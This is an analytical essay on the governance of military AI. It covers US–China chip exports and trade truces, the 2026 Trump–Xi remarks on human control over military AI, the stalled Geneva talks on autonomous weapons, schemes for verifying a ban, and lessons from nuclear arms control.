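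Dario Amodei and other opponents of the sales reply that the chips would strengthen China's army even if the licence bars the army from using them. A Chinese company can train a model on licensed chips and publish it, as DeepSeek publishes its models, and the army can then download it. The military vehicle that Norinco unveiled in 2025 already used DeepSeek's AI.

The chips would add more to some of China's weapons than to others. A program that recognises tanks from a drone is small, and an army can train it without a huge data centre. Large numbers of H200s would matter more for software that sorts intelligence or plans operations, for cyberattacks, and for China's progress in AI generally. The case against selling is therefore strongest for people who, like Amodei, expect the overall lead in AI to decide wars.

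Beijing turned out to be reluctant to take the chips, although both sides of this dispute had tended to assume that China would take them if it could. CSIS wrote after the Beijing summit in May 2026 that no H200s had reportedly reached China, because the Chinese authorities were restricting purchases. Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

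Beijing seems to have kept out many more H200s than it let in. About 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, while several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, the quarter's sales come to about 80,000 chips, and the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, attributed the "paucity of orders" to China's wish to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If he is right, Beijing is making its companies use worse chips to avoid depending on Washington, even though they badly need computing power. American officials may have encouraged this. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology, and Beijing soon told companies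 to avoid the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip then on offer.

This weakens the claim that sales keep China dependent, since Washington can't threaten to withdraw chips that Beijing won't accept. It also makes it hard to argue that licensed sales have helped China's army much so far. Rented chips may have helped more. Chinese companies have trained models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres, and ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a rule against this that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November. Foreign data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and some other countries must now identify who is using them, and exporters need more licences to sell chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

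In early December the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, and Congress was looking into past sales. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, expected more questions in 2027.

Washington offered the chips for a share of the revenue and did not ask for limits on weapons in return.

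### From Lima to Busan

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the commitment on nuclear weapons, so neither can easily deny making it.

Trade did not bring about the agreement. In early December, Washington tightened its chip controls again and Beijing banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The two leaders could agree because neither wanted software to start a nuclear war. The commitment required them to give up little, and it did not cover drones or any other conventional weapon.

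The trade war of 2025 was much worse. In April, American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 per cent and Chinese tariffs on American goods reached 125 per cent. China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. On 9 October it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export even some goods made abroad, if they contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It said it would generally refuse applications that involved foreign militaries. Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff.

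Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to ease trade restrictions. China suspended the new rules for a year. The United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and it cut one of its tariffs from 20 to 10 per cent. China also temporarily lifted its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for civilian buyers, but kept the ban on sales to American military users.

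Interdependence did restrain both governments here, much as Montesquieu would have expected. Each saw that the other could do serious damage, and they held back tariffs and export controls. But at Busan neither government promised anything about its weapons, and China explicitly excluded the US military from the minerals part of the deal.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments agreed to set up boards to manage trade in non-sensitive goods. This leaves out most of the goods that matter for weapons. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the two sides had not discussed chip controls. China announced a dialogue on AI, but Washington did not confirm it at the time.

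Xi paid a state visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, including the Board of Trade. The two sides set up the AI dialogue, with the next round due in November, and agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their militaries promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That memorandum could matter more than anything else on the list if a faulty drone ever hits a ship near Taiwan, provided that the two militaries have finished it and answer each other's calls.

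The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

On 9 November, the day before the trade truce was due to lapse, China extended its side of it to 10 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026). A 24 per cent tariff on American goods remains suspended, a 10 per cent tariff stays in place, and the waivers for some critical minerals continue. Bessent had said in September that two more months would give the two sides time to see what else they could do. They had not yet finalised their plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods on each side. China also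 warned that it might change its tariffs if Washington replaced those that American courts had struck down.

The Busan truce ran for a year, and its extension runs for two months. On Copeland's theory, trade that may stop so soon restrains neither side much. A magnet factory takes years to build, so a company deciding whether to build one outside China would be unwise to rely on the truce. The planned tariff cuts are also small. Thirty billion dollars is less than 1 per cent of China's annual exports, so the threat of losing the cuts would not deter Beijing from building a weapon it really wanted.

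Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement of the disputes over AI chips and export controls. The meeting was friendly even though the rule on rented chips had been issued on the day Trump left for Asia. The two governments can evidently stay on good terms while denying each other the goods they consider most dangerous.

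### What the leaders agreed about military AI

The day after Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement on AI in war. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in several ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

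Taken literally, a commitment to keep a human in every military decision would rule out the Harpy, the V2U and any air defence that fires by itself. A commitment to have a human in the launch of every major operation would be much weaker and would rule out almost nothing that either army plans. A general could satisfy it by ordering an attack and releasing a thousand drones that choose their own targets. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already sets a stricter standard than that. The stronger reading is hard to believe, because Hegseth had asked for money for millions of autonomous weapons only a month earlier.

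The Chinese account is vaguer still. In the report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report presents this as Xi's proposal, not as an agreement between the two men, and does not mention military decisions. Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence", the last being his administration's name for AI.

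There is no published joint text to settle the matter. The 2024 statement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments had put the same promise in writing. A promise known from a television interview is much easier to reinterpret, and an American president could hardly accuse China of breaking a promise it never published.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did approve a declaration in Shenzhen that day. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) has four points, on reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war, which the three say "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not mention AI or autonomous weapons, which diplomats were discussing in Geneva the same week. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable for the dialogue,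 and Putin himself described the declaration as modest in its aims and binding on nobody.

A weak agreement on military AI could still be useful. If both armies really kept a human in the decision to start a major operation, neither would need to fear that the other's software might start a war on its own. Each side has its own reasons to want this, so they could probably have agreed to it without a trade deal.

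### Whether trade bought any restraint

The best evidence that trade helped is how the AI talks came about. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two teams discussed AI during their trade consultations in September. Bessent speaks for Washington on both subjects. The trade truce also gave the two presidents reasons to meet three times in 2026, and it is hard to imagine an AI incident channel emerging from the tariff war of April 2025.

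But American and Chinese officials also held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Washington was tightening its export controls and had just announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars. The nuclear statement followed six months later. Good trade relations therefore don't seem necessary for such talks, though they probably make them easier and more frequent. Bessent said the two countries' competition over AI would not affect what the leaders had agreed.

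Neither country bought fewer weapons. During the truce, the Pentagon requested record funding for drones and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, and China adopted a five-year plan that prioritizes warfare built around AI. Each build-up might have been larger without the truce, but no official on either side has called it a reason to build less.

In two cases the United States seems to have held back from punishing China to protect trade. In December 2025 the administration put off sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data. CSIS attributes the delay to officials' fear of damaging the trade deal. In November 2026 Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed curbs on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

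A ban that relied on trade penalties would face the same difficulty. If Washington hesitates to impose them after one of the largest espionage campaigns ever aimed at it, Beijing might reasonably expect it to hesitate over a hidden drone programme, for which the evidence would usually be less clear. Washington might still act, because a secret arsenal would frighten it more than stolen phone records, but the threat would deter Beijing only if Beijing believed this beforehand.

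Trade has so far accompanied some useful talk about AI, but the bargaining has left out the weapons themselves. Neither government has tried to exchange trade concessions for restraint, so such a deal might still work. Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that finished chips would be a poor offer. Beijing would probably care more about the machines that make advanced chips, which China can't yet match, but Washington could not take back the skills and factories that China would gain from them. Lower tariffs would be safer to offer, because a government can raise them again.

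Beijing could offer a long-term supply of magnets in return for limits on American long-range drones. It would have to do so soon, since that supply will be worth less to Washington each time a refinery opens outside China.

### Russia

The United States has far less trade leverage over Russia than over China. Its goods trade with Russia fell from about $36 billion in 2021 to about $3.5 billion in 2024. Ending the remaining trade would cost Russia very little compared with its war.

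The sanctions also show that a trade ban does little to keep small computers out of weapons. Russia's Lancet drone carries one made by Nvidia, which is barred from selling to Russia, and Ukrainian intelligence reported finding another in the V2U drone. Middlemen in other countries buy such parts and send them on to Russia. Sanctions have made the parts more expensive and harder to get reliably, which helps Ukraine somewhat, but Russia has kept building the weapons.

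Lifting sanctions remains a possible reward. Russia would value access to Western banks, machinery and buyers, and has already been hurt by losing it. But Ukraine and its supporters want to use the same reward to end the war, and governments can't easily use it for both purposes. They may also lift some sanctions for other reasons. The Shenzhen declaration promises more fuel from all three countries without requiring any concession on weapons from Russia.

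China's trade with Russia is much larger, at well over $200 billion a year, and Russian drones use Chinese motors, batteries and fibre-optic cable. A threat to withhold those parts would affect the weapons directly, which a tariff on soybeans could not do. China officially forbids the export of drones for military use, but it has continued to let the parts through.

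## Whether a ban could be agreed and checked

A threat to cut off trade can support a ban only if governments have agreed on one and can tell when someone breaks it. The talks in Geneva have not produced a ban, and it is hard to prove that a drone can't choose its own targets.

### How the Geneva talks ended in November 2026

The CCW's review conference in Geneva was due to run from 16 to 20 November 2026. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision. In the early hours of 21 November, the delegates settled for two more years of expert work. According to Jurist, the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should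 be binding.

Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, described the bargaining to Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, not to "negotiate" one, and they dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence. Russia had also blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so the delegates met informally all week and never adopted an agenda.

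Campaigners called the result the lowest common denominator, while the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward. The United States did not get what it wanted either. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument. It got two years, and whether the instrument would be binding was left open.

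Counts of the treaty's supporters differ because they measure different things. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots says that 130 countries support a binding instrument. During the conference it counted 98 that supported one or were open to negotiating one. Fewer had committed to a particular text. In September 2025, 39 states called for immediate negotiations based on the expert group's draft. By August 2026 more than 70 had said they were ready to negotiate on that basis, 66 of them parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The campaign counts only about a dozen opponents, but they include the United States, Russia and Israel.

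The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show the balance of opinion more clearly. In November 2025, 156 states in its disarmament committee voted for a resolution urging completion of the Geneva work. The United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). In 2026 the number in favour was 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions are not binding. The United States had voted for a milder one in 2023, so its opposition may not be permanent.

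### What Washington, Moscow and Beijing want

The United States argues that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. In a paper of 4 November 2026, it added that states could adopt non-binding rules faster and update them as the technology changes. It also said that nobody has shown the weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce danger to civilians.

Some of this is persuasive. A drone that recognises a tank may well kill fewer bystanders than a barrage of shells. A treaty that described today's software would soon be out of date, but one that regulated what people must do could stay current for longer. The American argument also concerns harm to civilians, which the CCW exists to limit. Even a weapon that perfectly distinguishes soldiers from civilians can frighten a rival into arming, so a treaty written only to protect civilians might do little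 about an arms race.

The United States has also resisted rules much milder than a ban. According to a Washington Post report, American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from the text on the last day of the September talks. One would have required humans to review targets chosen by AI (IANS, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, 2026). Others would have required the weapons to work predictably and reliably. A summary by China's state news agency, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), adds that each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed session and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

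Several of the deleted rules resemble ones in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, so Washington was refusing to promise other countries what it already required of its own forces. It may want to remain free to waive those rules, or it may intend to drop them. It had not published the updated directive by late September, although the president's 90-day deadline had passed.

Russia also says that existing law is enough and that any rules must take account of states' defence interests. It is fighting a war in which jamming makes autonomy valuable, so it would give up more than most countries by accepting a ban now.

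China is more favourable to a treaty, but the ban it proposes would forbid very little. In April 2018 its delegation called for a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons and stressed that it should cover only their use. CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) points out that China's air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms on the same day. A ban on use alone would have allowed that contest.

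China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) narrowed the target further. It describes an "unacceptable" weapon by five characteristics:

1. It carries enough explosive, or has some other means, to kill.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
5. It learns by itself and develops beyond what humans expected.

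China proposed a ban on weapons that have all five. The ban would not cover the Harpy, because it attacks only radars that match its library and doesn't learn. It also would not cover a drone swarm that its operators could call back. Probably no army would want a weapon it could neither aim nor stop, and using one would already be illegal because the laws of war forbid indiscriminate attacks. Gerald Mako concludes in his Lieber Institute analysis that China's threshold leaves out many of the weapons China is developing.

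China says it will support a binding treaty when conditions are mature, meaning after states agree on definitions. In September 2026 it joined the consensus on a definition that requires none of the last three characteristics. This removes one reason for delay. But the definition only settles which weapons the talks cover, and China can still insist that a treaty ban only the worst of them. China's *Working paper* (2025) also favours keeping the talks in the CCW and deciding by consensus, so China would keep a veto.

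Chinese diplomats can therefore support a ban while the United States and Russia take the blame for blocking it. If the United States dropped its opposition, the talks would soon show whether China would accept a ban covering weapons it wants.

### Autonomy is hard to see from outside

Treaty inspectors could count drones, but they could not tell from a count which ones were autonomous. A remote-controlled drone needs a camera so that its operator can see, and often a small computer to steady the flight or hold a target after the signal drops. An autonomous drone can use the same camera and computer, and may differ only in a program that a technician can load in minutes. A missing radio would be a clue, but an army could leave the radio in and not use it.

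Even an accurate inspection would soon go out of date. If inspectors examined every drone in a warehouse on Monday and found that each one needed a human's permission to attack, the owner could remove that requirement with a software update on Tuesday. To enforce a ban on having autonomous weapons, inspectors would therefore need either constant access to the software or some way to stop armies from changing it.

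### Gubrud and Altmann's records

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann tried to get round this problem by checking attacks. In Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, they started from the worry that a state which breaks an arms agreement may gain an advantage over one that keeps it. Their answer was to have each state keep records that could prove a human had controlled an attack. In outline, the scheme works like this:

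1. For every attack, the control system records what the operator saw, what the operator ordered and when, and who was responsible.
2. A computer turns the record into a short code called a cryptographic hash. The same record always gives the same code, but changing a single frame of the video gives a different one. Nobody can reconstruct the video from the code.
3. The state keeps the record secret and stores the time-stamped code where it can't alter it later, for instance with the organisation that runs the treaty.
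4. If another country suspects that an attack was autonomous, the organisation asks for the record of that attack.
5. Inspectors compute the code again. If it matches, the state has not changed the record since it stored the code, and the inspectors can look at what the operator did.

A state that could not produce a matching record would be under suspicion. Gubrud and Altmann would add routine inspections of the places where armies develop, test, make and store remote-controlled and nearly autonomous weapons. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they write that they expect each country's own intelligence services to find any forbidden programme large enough to be a strategic threat. Altmann defended the idea again in *Verification Is Possible* (2024), by which time around 40 countries had armed drones.

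The hash lets a state commit itself to a record without showing it to anyone, so the state exposes its sensors and tactics only when somebody challenges a particular attack.

But a matching code proves only that nobody altered the record afterwards. An army could let the drone choose its target, then stage a recording in which an operator seems to give the order. To prevent this, the treaty organisation would have to seal the recording equipment and make sure the codes arrived within minutes or hours. An army could also leave an attack out of the records. The victim would then have to show whose drone it was, which would be hard because a loitering munition destroys itself when it hits.

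A genuine record may not mean much either. If software proposes a thousand targets and an operator approves each in a second, the records will show a human order every time. Inspectors could measure how long operators took, but the treaty would have to set a minimum time.

Jamming is another difficulty, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't show an operator what it sees. This is also the situation in which armies most want autonomy. A strict rule would make such a drone break off its attack. A looser rule would let it continue against a target the operator had already chosen, but inspectors would then need to know whether it had switched targets on the way.

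Random checks would catch regular cheating much better than rare cheating. Suppose inspectors examine one recorded attack in 100 and can always recognise a fake record. If an army has faked *k* records, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − 0.99^*k*.

An army that faked ten records would have about a 10 per cent chance of being caught, and one that faked 100 would have a 63 per cent chance. Even if treaty partners were sure to respond, the penalty would have to be more than ten times the gain from cheating to deter an army from faking ten records, but only about 1.6 times the gain to deter it from faking 100. These assumptions are generous, but they support Gubrud and Altmann's view that a treaty could discourage large-scale use.

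The scheme offers much less protection against a surprise attack. An army could keep perfect records for years while it stored autonomous software for its drones, then load the software on the first day of a war. The missing records would prove the violation only after the attack had succeeded. Inspections of laboratories and test ranges might give some warning, but only if inspectors could see enough of the software to know what it was for.

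### Why thorough inspection may be unacceptable

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states might refuse such inspections even if they meant to comply. They argue that a deal must let each side see enough to be sure that the other is complying, but not so much that it learns how to defeat the other in a war. No deal is possible if the least inspection that would reassure a rival is more than a state can safely allow.

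In one of their cases, Iraq, UN inspectors searched for forbidden weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein feared that what they learned about his guards and hiding places would reach Washington, and American intelligence did use the inspections to spy on his security services. He obstructed the inspectors even though Iraq had by then destroyed most of the weapons, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had kept them.

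Coe and Vaynman find the same problem among the great powers between the world wars and between the superpowers in the Cold War. Together with Iraq, these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. It is hard to show that fear of exposure was the main obstacle in each case, because states that distrust each other's inspectors usually distrust each other's intentions too.

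The risk that inspections would expose military secrets looks severe for autonomous weapons. To know that a drone can't attack by itself, an inspector would have to study its software. The same software would reveal how the drone recognises a tank, and therefore how to disguise one. An inspector who copied the software would also have a working program, whereas seeing a new tank isn't enough to build one. A state could open less of its software, but its rival would then have less reason to believe it was complying.

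Dual-use technology makes this worse. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that having civilian uses does not by itself rule out a deal. In their account, the difficulty depends on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology has spread through the army and the economy. Agreement is hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, because inspectors then have to look closely, which exposes many military and commercial secrets.

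Small drones come close to that combination. Farmers and film crews use the same motors, cameras and chips as armies, and object-recognition software has even more civilian uses. Uncrewed combat jets, by contrast, have no civilian equivalent and need a runway or a launcher, so foreign governments could count the jets without examining their software, though they still wouldn't know how autonomous the jets were.

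### What other bans suggest

Supporters of a treaty point out that states have banned weapons before. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) draws on earlier treaties for a model that would require meaningful human control and ban weapons that operate without it. The precedents differ a good deal in what armies gave up and whether anyone could catch a cheat:

| Weapon and year of treaty | Value to an army | How easily others can detect cheating | China, Russia and the United States |
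|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low in battle: slow and hard to control | Very hard; no inspections | All joined |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Moderate, but low against troops with masks and suits | Fairly easy at declared sites, with regular inspections | All joined |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Hard before use; no inspections | All joined |
| Anti-personnel landmines, 1997 | Fairly high for a defender | Easy once laid, harder in storage | None joined |

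The great powers joined the bans on weapons they could do without, whether or not anyone could check compliance. Four cases can't establish a rule, but they fit Ted Greenwood's conclusion that agreements had not held back weapons the United States wanted and could build.

China's preferred precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, which worked early in the weapon's development. In 1995 a Chinese company was advertising such a laser and the Pentagon cancelled an American programme, and no army has used blinding lasers widely since. But armies gave up little, because they kept the lasers that measure distances or temporarily dazzle an enemy. The ban also covers only use and transfer, not development or production, and China's 2018 proposal left much the same gap.

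In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections under the biological weapons treaty, which the Soviet Union had secretly broken. The United States said inspections would endanger military and commercial secrets without catching cheats, which is almost exactly the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

The ban on chemical weapons is a more hopeful precedent. The chemical industry is large and dual-use, yet inspectors visit its plants and have confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members declared. The treaty lets a state cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, so inspections reveal less. However, Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined. Chemical inspectors can also look for a physical substance such as nerve agent, which is easier to check than a drone's software because the software may be changed the day after an inspection.

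Landmines are probably the closest match to autonomous weapons in military value, because they are cheap and help an outnumbered defender. About 160 states still belong to the treaty banning landmines, but Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left it between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia. States that share a border with a threatening neighbour might abandon a ban on autonomous weapons for the same reason.

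The landmine treaty also shows how supporters of a ban could avoid the veto in Geneva. Its backers negotiated it outside the CCW, and others did the same with cluster bombs in the Oslo process. Rauf says the states keenest on rules for autonomous weapons are increasingly prepared to do the same if the CCW stays blocked. They could finish a treaty without the United States, Russia or China, but it would not bind those three countries.

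Such a treaty might still reduce the number of countries selling autonomous weapons, and so slow the weapons' spread to the warlords and terrorists who worried the signers of the 2015 open letter. It might also influence states that stayed out. The United States, for example, never joined the landmine treaty but almost entirely stopped laying such mines after 1991. However, it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

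### A full ban or a narrower one

If it worked, a ban on developing, owning and using autonomous weapons would do the most to remove the fear of a hidden arsenal. It would also require armies to give up the most and inspectors to look the deepest. Gubrud and Altmann's records would be much better suited to a ban on use alone, because there would be attacks to check. But each side could still keep the weapons ready, so planners would have to prepare for them.

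Another option is to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants the ban to apply whether a weapon targets people by design or only in practice. He would also ban systems whose effects humans can't adequately understand, predict or control. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* quotes António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, calling the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed". Armies could keep autonomous weapons that target radars, tanks or ships, though these weapons would still kill the people inside.

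How much an army would lose under such a ban depends on the war it expects. Taiwan's defenders mainly want to sink ships, so they would lose little. In Ukraine, drones hunt individual soldiers, and an army short of operators would benefit from automating that. The United States and China could probably accept such a ban more easily than Russia, at least while the war in Ukraine lasts. China's 2022 paper already distinguishes weapons aimed at people from weapons aimed at equipment, although it doesn't propose to ban either kind outright.

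This ban would be only slightly easier to check. A program that finds trucks can be retrained to find soldiers, and inspectors examining the drone would see no difference. Attacks would leave better evidence. If one side's drones kept killing soldiers on foot, far from any vehicle and under heavy jamming, its claim that an operator had chosen each target would be hard to believe without records.

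Governments could also limit weapons they can see, whatever software those weapons use. The United States and China might cap the number of large uncrewed aircraft within range of each other's territory, whether or not a human controls them remotely. Satellites could watch the airfields, and neither side would have to show its code. But the cap would restrict remote-controlled aircraft as well as autonomous ones, so each side would give up more than under a ban on autonomous weapons alone. It also wouldn't cover small drones hidden in trucks, like those Ukraine used to attack Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb.

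The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, that a human should take part in launching any major operation, would be easier to keep than any of these. But it would be nearly impossible to check, because the evidence would be inside each side's command system. It can reassure a rival only as far as the rival believes the other side's leaders want to keep the launch decision for themselves.

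## How far the nuclear arms race is a guide

All sides in this debate cite the nuclear arms race. Supporters of a ban point to the treaties and the fall in the number of warheads. The world had about 70,300 warheads in 1986, including retired ones awaiting dismantling, and now has about 12,200 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, 2025). Supporters of building AI weapons reply that nuclear warheads kept the peace and that Moscow agreed to cuts only after Washington had matched its weapons. People who think fear drives arms races note that both countries built far more warheads than they could sensibly have used.

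### Who was reacting to whom

These are approximate numbers of warheads available for use, leaving out retired ones. The American figures before 2026 are official, and the rest are estimates.

| | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 5 | 0 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 1967 | 31,300 | 8,300 | 25 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,000 | 220 |
| 2026 | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |

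Bad information contributed to the early nuclear build-up, but correcting it did not stop the build-up. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs the following year showed that it had only a handful of launchers, fewer than the United States. The Kennedy administration still settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because the air force and its allies in Congress wanted more.

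After 1967 the American stockpile shrank by a quarter while the Soviet one grew almost fivefold. Harold Brown, defense secretary under President Carter, complained that the Soviet Union built whether the United States built or cut. This is good evidence against relying on one-sided restraint, although the Americans were mostly scrapping old short-range and air-defence warheads. The number of warheads on their long-range missiles and bombers more than doubled over the same period, so Moscow still had a large buildup to react to.

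China stayed out of the race for decades. It had a couple of hundred warheads when the superpowers had tens of thousands, because it wanted only enough to retaliate. A small nuclear arsenal can deter an attack because a few surviving warheads can destroy several cities, but a few hundred drones would do little to deter an enemy with a million.

### What the treaties limited

| Agreement | What it limited | How it ended |
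|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons beyond five states | Still in force |
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles, frozen for five years | Expired in 1977; both sides kept to it for some years |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Launchers, and how many could carry several warheads | Never ratified; both sides mostly kept to it until 1986 |
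| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | Long-range launchers and the warheads attributed to them | Expired in 2009 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads | Replaced in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

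SALT I shows how a race can move to whatever a treaty leaves out. It froze the number of launchers but not of warheads on each missile. The United States had begun fitting its missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated the agreement for President Nixon, later regretted not thinking harder about the consequences of such missiles. A cap on the number of drones would carry the same risk, since armies could keep improving the software.

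Even for nuclear weapons, the great powers agreed only on what they could check. Negotiators limited launchers because satellites could see silos and submarines. On-site inspections began with the INF Treaty, under which American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years. New START let inspectors check how many warheads a chosen missile carried. But no treaty has covered warheads in storage, which are small and easy to hide.

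The INF Treaty is strong evidence for the argument that a country should build weapons so that it can trade them away. In 1979 NATO decided to put American missiles in Western Europe unless the Soviet Union removed the ones it had aimed there. Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks when the American missiles arrived in 1983. Four years later the Soviet Union agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles if the United States destroyed 846. The deployment gave the United States something to trade, although the Soviet Union might have refused the deal if Mikhail Gorbachev had not come to power in 1985. A drone force could also serve as a bargaining chip, but inspectors can't confirm that an army has deleted every copy of a program the way they can confirm that it has destroyed a missile.

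### Greenwood's finding and the replies to it

Greenwood found that no agreement had stopped the United States from developing a weapons technology it wanted and could build. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk essay that quotes him, he allowed one possible exception on the Soviet side, SALT II, which may have held back the programme to put several warheads on existing missiles. In 1987 he added that the INF Treaty was arguably more significant, but that it stopped a particular use of known technology rather than the development of anything new.

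The United States gave up most of its planned missile defences under the ABM Treaty, but this is weak evidence against him, because the defences it could build in 1972 would not have stopped a large Soviet attack. The one site left under the treaty opened in 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it. When a later administration wanted missile defences and thought it could build them, it withdrew from the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), the United States withdrew from both this treaty and the INF Treaty because it no longer considered them to be in its national interest.

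But Greenwood's test is hard for any treaty to pass. A country may want a weapon only because its rival might build it. If a treaty removes that fear, the country stops wanting the weapon, and by Greenwood's test the treaty has achieved nothing. This matters for autonomous weapons because American officials say competitors may force them to build such weapons.

Greenwood also asked only about new technology, but treaties can reduce the number of existing weapons. In *New START on the Brink*, Liang and Kimball (2026) credit bilateral agreements with the large cuts in nuclear weapons since the Cold War. Kristensen and colleagues object when officials credit current or recent agreements for them, because most of the reduction happened in the 1990s.

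The timing suggests that much of the reduction in nuclear weapons happened because Washington and Moscow feared each other less. The American stockpile fell by almost half between 1990 and 1994, before START I came into force that December. In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or any inspections. The Cold War was ending, and neither expected the other to attack. START I still helped because it gave each side the right to check the long-range weapons that worried it most, even after relations worsened.

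### After New START

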